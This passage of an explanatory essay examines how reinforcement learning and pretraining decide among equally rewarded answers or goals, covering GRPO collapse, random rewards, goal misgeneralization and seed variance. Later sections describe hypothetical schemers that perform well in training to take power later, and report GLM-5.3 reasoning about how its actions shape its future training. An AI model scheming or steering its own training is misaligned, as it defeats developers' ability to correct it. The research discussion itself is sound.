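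Their equation holds only for the objective without a KL penalty, although they write that it holds regardless of KL regularization. With a penalty, each answer's effective reward is r − β log(π/π_ref), so once the ratio of A to B rises above 3 to 1, B's effective reward is slightly higher than A's, which pushes the ratio back down. This effect can be very weak. At 24 to 1, B's advantage is β log 8, which is about 0.4 if β is 0.2 but only 0.002 if β is 0.001.

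### Sampling and luck

Developers cannot compute these gradients exactly for a language model, so they estimate them from samples. A popular method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response receives an advantage

A_i = (r_i − m)/s,

where m is the mean reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others.

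If every response in the group earns the same reward, then every r_i equals m, all the advantages are zero, and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the gradient. In the example, about 13 percent of groups of four are all wrong and 3 percent are all correct. GRPO avoids favoring one equally rewarded answer over another only in these uniform groups. Consider a group with two As, one B and one C. The mean reward is 0.75, each correct response gets an advantage of 0.58, and C gets −1.73. Training reinforces A twice and B once, so the odds of A over B go up even though no step compares A with B.

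In the simple softmax model, the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the log-odds of A over B move in proportion to the number of As minus the number of Bs. On average that favors A, but about 13 percent of groups of four contain more Bs than As, and those updates move the odds toward B. If the step size is large enough, a few such updates early in training could make B the more common answer, and the average update would then favor B. An answer can also become so rare that the policy stops producing it, and then it is no longer reinforced. Two runs from the same starting model could therefore settle on different answers, though A is more likely to win. If A and B started with equal probabilities, the outcome would depend only on sampling noise.

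### Collapse in experiments

Sinha and colleagues tested the frequency effect in a grid where an agent can finish at either of two endpoints with the same reward. The endpoints differ only in how many paths lead to them, with 35 leading to the first and seven to the second. An agent trained with GRPO reached both endpoints early in training, but nearly 100 percent of its runs eventually ended at the first, despite an added bonus for randomness. Something similar might happen in a language model if one of two equally good answers can be worded in many more ways than the other.

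They also fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a small language model from Google, on HypoSpace, a benchmark that asks for hypotheses consistent with some observations and accepts any valid one. After GRPO training, the model's samples covered 16 percent of the valid hypotheses in a task on causal graphs, 32 percent in one on three-dimensional structures and 10 percent in one on Boolean formulas. With their proposed fix, which divides each reward by how often that answer occurs in the group, coverage rose to 44, 90 and 61 percent. GRPO had a KL penalty in these runs, so a penalty evidently doesn't guarantee variety. But the experiment only compares training methods, and some of the narrowness could have been in Gemma before training. An ideal penalty would have preserved that part. GX-Chen and colleagues' fix addresses this inherited narrowness by raising the reward for good answers that the reference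 model rarely gives.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compared GRPO with self-distillation in a toy experiment. The 100 possible actions were divided into four blocks, two of which earned an equal reward. GRPO kept both rewarded blocks at every positive penalty strength tested, while self-distillation collapsed onto the block that the starting policy slightly favored, whatever the penalty strength.

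In self-distillation, the model serves as its own teacher. The teacher is given a correct response that the model wrote earlier as a demonstration, and training moves the model's word-by-word predictions toward the teacher's. Common solutions appear more often as demonstrations, and each demonstration raises the probability the teacher assigns to similar solutions. Nicolicioiu and colleagues prove that even the ideal policy under this method can widen the gap between equally correct answers. If the demonstrations on average double the odds of answer A over answer B in the teacher's predictions, a ratio of 3 to 1 becomes almost 6 to 1 when the penalty is weak. The choice of algorithm can therefore break ties between equally correct answers, even when the starting model and the test of correctness stay the same.

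In a larger experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, to find paths through graphs in which several routes led to a correct target. Any complete path to a target earned the same reward, but the routes were not perfectly tied because some were shorter and hence easier. Self-distillation matched or exceeded GRPO in average accuracy but explored the fewest kinds of route. On new graphs with an edge missing from some of the routes, the self-distilled model solved none. GRPO also produced fairly little variety until the researchers added a reward for answers that differed from the rest of their group.

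### When the model cannot represent the ideal policy

The derivation of π* assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. Dymetman examines what happens when it can't, using sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, which makes 9 of the 27 sequences correct. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last symbol can't directly depend on the first. It therefore can't spread its probability over all nine correct sequences without also producing many wrong ones, though it can easily produce a single correct sequence by repeating one symbol three times.

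Dymetman trained this policy with exact gradients and a KL penalty of weight β. At β = 0.2, the three sequences that repeat one symbol had 97 percent of the probability. At β = 0.1, the single sequence 000 had 97 percent. The ideal policy would have given about 49 percent to the six correct sequences that don't repeat one symbol. A weak penalty makes any gain in accuracy outweigh a large loss of variety, and here the most accurate policies available put nearly all their probability on a few sequences.

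Dymetman points out that other policies of the same kind come much closer to the ideal distribution, but the one that best covers the correct answers is right only 39 percent of the time, barely better than the untrained model's 35 percent. Few developers would accept such low accuracy in return for more variety. It seems fairer to say that the policy was too inflexible to be both accurate and varied. A large language model is far more flexible, although Dymetman cites proofs that some simple rules produce distributions that no standard language model can match.

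Dymetman mentions in passing a result that is more worrying for large models. A policy that could condition on both earlier symbols was able to represent the ideal distribution, yet gradient training with a weak penalty still made it collapse. The early push toward accuracy led to a narrow solution before the penalty had much effect. Starting from a policy already trained with a stronger penalty greatly reduced the collapse, so the order of training mattered as well as the objective.

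Dymetman suggests replacing the usual KL penalty with a measure that rewards covering all the correct answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that researchers have neglected the choice of measure as a way to preserve variety.

Large models concentrate probability on fewer answers during this kind of training. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with GRPO, its average confidence in its answers to a competition exam rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the model became more overconfident. This fits the account of ties, but confidence would also rise if the model had only moved probability from wrong answers to right ones, so the result doesn't clearly separate the two explanations.

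A prompt that asks for a random choice among equal options comes closer to a case of equally rewarded answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94 percent of calls. For some prompts the gap in logits exceeded 14, or odds of over a million to one. The paper attributes this to post-training for instruction following, which can include both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show which stage is responsible. Supervised fine-tuning alone doesn't necessarily narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it could leave models with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the dataset.

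### Raters who prefer familiar text

So far the reward has been exactly equal for A and B. If it comes from human raters, it may lean slightly toward whichever answer sounds more familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and relate it to psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to believe what is easy to read. They model it by adding a term to the reward:

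r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x).

The reference model's log-probability stands in for familiarity, because pretraining teaches a model what text usually looks like. Substituting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy turns exp(α log π_ref/β) into π_ref raised to the power α/β, and therefore

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so the reference probabilities are squared and the ratio of A to B rises from 3:1 to 9:1. This happens even though the policy has reached its ideal and the KL penalty is working as intended. Weakening the penalty now increases the narrowing, which it did not do when the rewards were exactly equal.

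Zhang and colleagues call the bias a tie-breaker. The two answers are equal in true quality, but the bias gives the familiar one a higher reward. The policy would lose reward by switching to the other answer, so by the earlier test this is a slightly wrong reward and not an open choice. The familiar answer wins whether the reward is slightly wrong or the choice is open, and it would be hard to tell from the finished model which had happened.

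To test for the bias, they took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The response to which a pretrained model assigned higher probability tended to get a higher rating for overall helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the pretrained model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

This is good evidence that raters favor more probable text, but it is less clear that familiarity is the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more probable. The estimates also can't be used directly in the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues measured log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token amounts to 0.0057 for the whole response. With β at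 0.05, odds of 3 to 1 would rise only to about 3.4 to 1. The bias matters more when one answer is much more typical throughout. If two answers differ by 0.5 in average log-probability per token, the bias multiplies the odds between them by about 300.

The tie-breaker changes what models do by default, but much of what they learned in pretraining, including less typical answers, is still available. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses with their probabilities, the models' creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when they were asked for a single response. Models asked to name a US state kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas, but when asked for a distribution over states, they gave one close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus.

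### Were the formats in Echo Chamber tied?

If training favors the more common of several equally rewarded answers, the starting frequencies should predict which answer comes to dominate. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, tested something close to this by training small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The pretraining data included three sets of solved math problems with recognizable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code in two different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. They then trained the models on grade-school math problems with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 in any format.

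The models nearly always converged on one format, usually within a single pass through the problems, but it was not always the format that was most common at the start. One model with 150 million parameters began with 62 percent of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 percent in the TinyGSM format, but ended with almost all of them in the TinyGSM format.

This doesn't refute the account of ties, because the formats had different average rewards. Correct answers earn the same reward in any format, but a format's average reward is its accuracy. Suppose, using invented accuracies, that the model were right 40 percent of the time in the TinyGSM format, 20 percent of the time in the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and never in any other format. The average reward would be 0.236. TinyGSM's logit would rise at a rate of 0.28 × (0.40 − 0.236) = 0.046, and OpenMathInstruct1's would fall at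 a rate of 0.62 × (0.236 − 0.20) = 0.022. The rarer format would win because it was more accurate. In most of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the winner was the format with the highest accuracy at the start.

Neither a format's initial frequency nor its initial accuracy reliably predicted whether it would take over. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began with a similar mix of formats, and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. This time, however, the OpenMathInstruct1 format took over, and the final accuracy was lower. Models with one billion parameters tended to settle on ordinary language, in one case even though that format was the least common at the start and TinyGSM answers were more accurate. One plausible reason is that accuracy within a format changes during training. A format in which the model improves quickly may overtake one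 that began ahead, and the amount of pretraining data and the size of the model could both affect how quickly it improves.

The same study contains a purer example of a tie. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM began its solutions with a comment enclosed in either single or double quotation marks. The program runs identically with either, so the choice cannot affect the reward. During reinforcement learning, the model went from mixing the two to consistently using one. The softmax analysis predicts this kind of convergence, but a single stylistic habit in one small model is weak evidence.

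The KL penalty also had roughly the predicted effect. Raising its coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some answers in ordinary language, which disappeared under the weaker penalty, and left accuracy on a single attempt about the same. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts declined toward the end of training with the weaker penalty but held steady with the stronger one.

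Reinforcement learning can keep more than one strategy when each works better on a different kind of problem. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B two ways of solving arithmetic puzzles, working forward from the start or backward from the result. Forward reasoning suited puzzles that asked for the result of a series of operations, and backward reasoning suited those that asked for the unknown starting number. A model that had seen both methods in random order learned through GRPO to match the method to the puzzle and reached at least 95 percent accuracy. Models that had seen only one method leveled off at about 50 to 60 percent. The reward determined which method the model used for each kind of puzzle, but it could select only among methods the model had already learned, since no new ones appeared during reinforcement learning.

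### Rewards that carry no information

Random rewards create the most extreme tie. If a coin toss determines each reward, every response has the same expected reward, right or wrong, and in the simplest algorithms the updates average out to zero, so they push the model in no consistent direction. Shao and colleagues nevertheless reported in 2025 that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards improved its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute that followed, notes that two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely vanished on a newer competition exam.

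Shao and colleagues' explanation involves clipping, which PPO and GRPO use to limit each update. Typically, once a token's probability has risen by a certain proportion, such as 20 percent, further upward pushes have no effect in that update. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this ceiling at 0.024, but a token at 0.9 never reaches it, because its ceiling would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. The limit therefore restricts rare tokens more than common ones, and random pushes no longer cancel out. On this account, training strengthened Qwen2.5-Math's existing tendencies, including its tendency to reason in a style resembling code, which worked well on math problems.

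A rival explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6 percent of them, while Llama3.1-8B managed 3.8 percent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment and again found gains for the Qwen model but not for Llama. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that uninformative rewards cause Qwen2.5 models to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to account for the gains, and reports gains in other model families too. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how spread out the model's choices are.

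Contamination would make the improvement in mathematics largely illusory, but the result would still be relevant to ties. Memorized answers also come from pretraining, and rewards assigned by coin toss contained no information about whether to use them. However, a 21-point gain on a test that the model may have partly memorized is weak evidence of how strongly ordinary training amplifies ordinary habits.

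*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. In one condition, an instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning came before the random tokens, and in the other the tokens stood alone. After 500 training steps, accuracy differed sharply between the two conditions, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Neither the rewards nor the random tokens contained any information about mathematics. The researchers think the instruction prompted the model to produce the kind of reasoning it had already learned, and some of the random updates then reinforced it.

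## What the network brings: simplicity, pretrained features and chance

So far the tied options have mostly been answers to a single prompt. Whole solutions can also tie, such as "follow the manual" and "do what is best for the customer" in the customer-service example. Which one a model learns then depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some solutions over others that fit equally well.

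Part of that bias comes from gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps and tends to find solutions built on simple or easily extracted features. Pretraining adds to the bias by making some features much stronger than others before post-training begins. Chance also affects which solution training finds, through the random seed, a number the training program uses to generate random choices such as the network's starting weights and the order of the examples.

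### How one feature gets ahead

A small model can show all of these influences. Suppose a network must sort pictures into two classes, and color and shape each identify the class perfectly. Let x_k be the strength with which feature k shows up in the input. The network passes each feature through two layers with weights u_k and v_k, so feature k contributes x_k·u_k·v_k to m, the margin by which the network favors the right class. The loss is −log σ(m), as in DPO. If u_k and v_k start out equal, gradient descent with very small steps makes their product a_k grow at the rate

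da_k/dt = 2 · (1 − σ(m)) · x_k · a_k,

which gives a_k(t) = a_k(0) · exp(2 x_k G). Here G is the total of 1 − σ(m) over training so far, and it is the same for both features.

A feature therefore grows faster if it is stronger in the input, and it grows in proportion to its starting weight. The table shows how much each feature contributes if training stops at m = 3, when the network gives the right class a probability of about 95 percent.

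| Case | Strength: color, shape | Starting weight: color, shape | Contribution to m: color, shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color is easier to extract | 3, 1 | 0.01, 0.01 | 2.95, 0.05 |
| Shape has a head start from pretraining | 3, 1 | 0.01, 0.50 | 1.26, 1.74 |
| Equally easy, random starting weights | 1, 1 | 0.01, 0.02 | 1.00, 2.00 |

If a later picture combines the color of one class with the shape of the other, the network classifies it by whichever feature contributes more. That is color in the first case and shape in the other two, although all three networks did equally well in training. In the first case the network hardly learns shape, because color soon removes most of the error that drives learning. In the second case, longer training would let color overtake shape once m passed about 4.1, so even the decision to stop training can determine which feature the network uses.

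Features in real networks interact far more than this. But a bias toward simplicity appears even without gradient descent. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis gave small networks random weights and recorded which function of seven yes-or-no inputs each one computed. They reported in 2019 that simple functions turned up vastly more often than they would if all 2^128 possible functions were equally likely.

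### Coins, corners and yellow gems

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them for the wrong goal. The researchers trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

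Putting the coin somewhere random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A small change to training can therefore break a tie between goals, if someone has noticed the tie. In another experiment, the agent learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, so the corner was no longer a perfect guide, the agent kept using location until the region was quite large.

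Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy, a goal that accompanies the intended one, when it uses simpler features or offers more frequent feedback. They illustrate the second point with a maze where the agent needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. These results fit the explanation, but they don't isolate simplicity or frequent feedback as the cause.

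The best-known experiment compares color with shape. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. An obvious explanation is that color is directly present in the pixels, whereas the network has to learn to compute shape.

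### Retraining the maze agent a thousand times

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agents were using something more arbitrary than color. The researchers trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze, which cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

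It also removed a possible flaw in the original comparison. The program shrinks each picture before passing it to the agent, which in the original maze made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. An agent might have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects to prevent this, and the first agent they trained still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

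The researchers then repeated the training 100 times, changing only the random seed, and tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the gem to a red line, though several equally skilled agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents went for the line, while others still went for the gem. If the agents had learned "yellow" rather than "line", this change should have made no difference.

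The way the agents receive color explains this. They receive each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. Against a black background, the objects appear in the red and green grids as follows.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | line | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |
| Red line | line | nothing |
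| Green line | nothing | line |

An agent can find the yellow line using either the red or the green channel. If it relies on green, it can't see a red line, so when offered a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem and seems to have learned to pursue color. If the same agent is offered a green line and a yellow gem, it can detect both, but the line looks exactly like its training goal in the green channel. It may well choose the line and seem to have learned to pursue shape, though neither description matches what it learned.

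If this account is right, agents that choose a green line over a red one should also choose a yellow gem over a red line. Among 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds, the first preference explained 56 percent of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned the shape after all, along with a weaker preference for green.

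How much chance matters seems to depend on the backgrounds. The original textures are spread unevenly over the color channels, which probably made one channel easier to use and led most agents to the same solution. On black backgrounds, red and green are almost equally useful, and the agents split roughly evenly between favoring red lines and favoring green ones, though many have no strong preference. Similarly, the small model above comes to rely on the easier feature whatever the seed, but when features are equally easy, the result depends on its random starting weights. Langosco's team may have found consistent behavior across several seeds because one feature was easier.

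Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three color channels, and tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects. Exactly one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. They put the rate of such outliers on the scale of 1 in 500, but a single case is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Anyone who searches 22 measurements of each of 512 agents will also find something unusual. Still, each agent played 1,000 mazes per pair, so the odd preference was a real property of that agent.

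The researchers acknowledge that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything meaningful about color or shape. Their warning about explanations seems to apply more widely. If developers train a large model once and work out why it behaves as it does, the explanation might not hold for a second model trained the same way with a different random seed.

### Seeds in language models

Evidence that seeds matter outside mazes goes back several years. D'Amour and colleagues, who popularized the term underspecification, retrained models from several fields with new seeds. The retrained versions scored about the same on ordinary test data, but their scores differed on data unlike the training set.

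In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of a small added layer. Their accuracy on ordinary test sentences ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 percent. But on a special test with examples such as "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent. In the training data, sentences that share most of their words usually do follow from one another, so a rule about shared words did nearly as well as one about grammar.

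Sellam and colleagues (2021) also varied the seed for pretraining itself. Across 25 versions of BERT, the correlation between a model's reading of pronouns and the gender statistics of occupations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.7. A developer who trained only one of them could have got a model that relied on gender stereotypes a little or a lot, depending only on the seed.

BERT is tiny by current standards, and neither study concerned a chatbot with anything like goals. Newer work on language models mostly adds evidence about pretrained features. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give archaic names for birds, and it sometimes answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming, for example, that the United States has 38 states. A narrow rule about birds would have fit the training data just as well. Presumably the broader solution had an advantage because the people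 who used those bird names in the pretraining text lived in the 19th century and described the world as it was then.

### Selection by behavior

Two recent proposals offer ways to predict what a language model will be like when several solutions fit its training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as selection among cognitive patterns, which are computations in a network that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns responsible for rewarded actions. A pattern counts as a motivation if it favors actions that the language model believes will lead to a particular result.

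Take a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. The essay describes several kinds of motivation that could earn the maximum:

- A fitness-seeker aims at reward itself, or at something close to it, such as keeping its influence over the model's behavior.
- A schemer wants something that lies beyond training, such as as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and performs well in training so that it will have the power to pursue it later.
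- A kludge is a bundle of narrower drives, perhaps one for passing tests and one for pleasing the reward model, that together produce the same behavior.

All three produce the same behavior in training, but a schemer might later try to take power while a kludge might keep behaving much as before. Selection doesn't favor any of them over the others, so the outcome depends on what the essay calls implicit priors, meaning every influence other than selection. Simplicity may favor fitness-seekers and schemers, since one general goal can replace many special rules. Speed favors kludges, because a ready-made habit requires less reasoning than working out what serves a distant goal. The motivation developers intended may also have a high prior if pretraining and their written guidelines make it prominent.

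The essay compares this to Bayesian inference. If we take the comparison literally, the odds of motivation A over motivation B after n training episodes are

odds after training = odds before training · exp(n·δ),

where δ measures how much more strongly each episode selects for A than for B. In an exact tie, δ is 0 and the prior settles everything. The result has the same form as the ideal policy with a KL penalty, except that this prior includes the network's leanings toward simplicity and speed as well as its habits from pretraining.

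The formula also shows how easily a small difference in reward can break a tie. Suppose the prior favors the intended motivation over reward-seeking by 20 to 1, but training occasionally rewards cheating, which gives reward-seeking an advantage of 0.01 per episode. After 300 episodes the odds are even, and after 1,000 they favor reward-seeking by about 1,100 to 1. So when rewards are flawed, the motivation the designers intended may not be among the tied options at all. In practice training is less thorough than this, because it can reinforce only what a model actually does. According to the essay, many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded.

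Kludges of narrow drives also become less likely as training grows more varied. The narrow drives may fail in each new kind of task, while a general motivation still leads to rewarded actions and so is reinforced. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one drive for each may be enough.

The formula does not account for luck or the order of events. If developers penalize an agent early for a crude cheat, it may never try a subtler one that would have earned more reward. According to the essay, its own model will not be much help if motivations depend heavily on such histories. The results from the mazes and BERT suggest they sometimes can.

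### Selection among characters

Anthropic's proposal, *the persona selection model* (February 2026), gives pretraining a much larger role. To predict text written by and about people, a network must learn to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the model produces when it talks to users. Training examples serve as evidence about what the Assistant is like. For a possible character h and training responses y₁, y₂ and so on to prompts x₁, x₂ and so on, this gives

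P(h | training) ∝ P(h) · P(y₁ | x₁, h) · P(y₂ | x₂, h) · …

If two characters are equally likely to give every training response, the odds between them stay as pretraining left them. But characters that earn equal reward can still differ in how likely they are to give those responses. Suppose a rule-bound clerk and a caring clerk would take the same action in every customer-service case in the training data, but the wording of each reply is 10 percent more probable from the caring clerk. After 50 replies, the odds have shifted toward the caring clerk by a factor of 1.1^50, or about 117. The tone of the examples would then settle whether the model follows the manual or helps the customer when the two conflict, even though nobody chose the tone for that purpose.

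The bird names fit this account well, and so does an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code. This training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, but the effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The model learns to write the same code in both cases, but writing it on request doesn't suggest malice.

There is also evidence from inside the networks. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters and was already present before post-training. *The persona selection model* cautions that researchers may find features carried over from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones, which would make this kind of evidence look stronger than it is.

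Some model behavior doesn't resemble that of any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself. Anthropic attributes this to the model trying to portray the Assistant and doing it badly. That may be true, but if any inhuman behavior can count as a failed portrayal, it is hard to say what would refute the theory. Anthropic leaves open how much of a model's behavior the Assistant character explains.

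The two proposals are compatible if the distribution over characters is one of the implicit priors. They differ in emphasis, and the difference may grow, because the behavioral selection model predicts that imitation of pretraining text will matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning. Researchers could test whether pretraining breaks the tie by giving two base models with different pretraining the same reinforcement learning, several times each with different seeds. If it does, the results should differ between the base models and agree across seeds. A general pull toward simple or fast solutions would instead lead both models to the same result, while chance would make the results vary across seeds. The BERT results are a reason to use several seeds, since those copies shared all their pretraining and still diverged.

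### Does it matter how many goals fit?

Another approach is to count the goals compatible with good performance in training. Almost any long-term goal gives a capable model a reason to perform well, but only a few goals amount to seeking reward. So there are far more possible schemers than fitness-seekers, and some people take this as a reason to expect schemers. Joe Carlsmith examined such counting arguments at length in a 2023 report on scheming, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists them among its implicit priors.

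We can't infer much about probability from a count of goals alone. A million scheming goals with a prior of one in a billion each have a combined prior of one in a thousand, which is less than that of a single fitness-seeking goal with a prior of one in a hundred. The count also depends on how finely we describe goals. Wanting paperclips and wanting staples could be two goals or one, and we could also divide reward-seeking into wanting a high number in memory, wanting a high number in the log file, and so on. To make a forecast from a count, we need a measure, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each solution, and it has to reflect what networks actually learn.

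Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pressed this objection in 2024 with a comparison to overfitting. Neural networks generalize well, even though far more of the functions that fit a training set fail on new data than succeed. Someone who simply counted those functions would wrongly predict that networks almost never generalize. The experiment with random weights also supports this objection, since a few simple functions accounted for a share of the results far out of proportion to their number.

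This defeats any argument that gives every goal equal weight, but it doesn't show that networks learn the intended goal. Good performance on new examples of the same kind rules out only solutions that fail on them, and equally rewarded goals all succeed on them. The CoinRun agent generalized well to new levels with the coin at the end. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser argument, that many kinds of goal would lead to scheming and we don't know of anything in training that would reliably avoid them all. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the possibility, but it can't be used to estimate how likely scheming is. Better evidence about the measure would require training many models and seeing which solutions they reach.

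### Models that reason about their own training

A model's own reasoning might also break ties. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report for the safety organization Apollo Research that this Chinese language model occasionally reasons, unprompted, that training could reinforce its current behavior. It sometimes chooses how to act partly by considering what kind of agent it wants to be in future. OpenAI describes similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. If two actions earn the same reward and a model picks the one it wants strengthened, training will reinforce that choice and could entrench a leaning the model already had. In the GLM-5.3 examples, the model seemed to believe it was protecting goals its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could protect other goals. Højmark and Newman found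 this reasoning in transcripts of evaluations, which can't show whether it ever changed the outcome of training.

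## The values reward models and policies keep from earlier training

A reward model is usually built from an existing language model, so it starts with whatever that model learned from its pretraining text. If the comparisons used to train the reward model carry no information about some value, the linear model of silent features implies that the reward model will keep the base model's leaning on that value. The most thorough test of this is *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which compared reward models built on Meta's Llama models with others built on Google's Gemma models.

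### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model gives any response a score, so in principle we could learn what it favors by asking a question and scoring every possible answer. There are too many long answers to score, but one-token answers are limited to the model's vocabulary, which is about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every one-token answer, a method they call exhaustive token search.

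Two reward models, trained by the same developer on the same preference data, scored answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, while the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest.

The researchers also measured how similarly ten reward models ranked the tokens. Models with the same base tended to rank them similarly, but the models' positions on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, predicted similarity much better. Once the analysis included those positions, the base model added little to the prediction. Three of the four Gemma-based models also ranked above every Llama-based one on the leaderboard, which made the two influences hard to separate.

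The 2026 study tested the difference with many more questions and with two word lists from psychology. The agency list covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success", "skills" and "freedom". The communion list covers forming and maintaining relationships, with words such as "love", "friends" and "family". Experts compiled both lists to measure these concerns in ordinary writing.

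Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, score 263 words as answers to 54 questions. Half the questions were slightly different wordings of a request for the best thing, and half were the same for the worst thing. For each question and model, the researchers took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed.

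The two groups overlap a good deal. Their averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from the group with the higher average will be higher than one from the other group about 61 percent of the time. The Llama-based models also don't always rank freedom above love. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models' top tens included five communion words and no agency words.

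The reversal on the negative questions rules out the possibility that the models simply gave high scores to warm-sounding words, because they would then have scored those words high for the worst thing too. Some of the study's other results did not pass this check. Using a second set of word lists, for five moral concerns, the researchers found that Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for the best thing, while Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher. But those differences kept the same direction when the question asked for the worst thing, which looks more like a habit of favoring certain words than a value. The difference for words about care did reverse, with Gemma-based models ranking them higher on the positive questions.

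### The same difference in the base models

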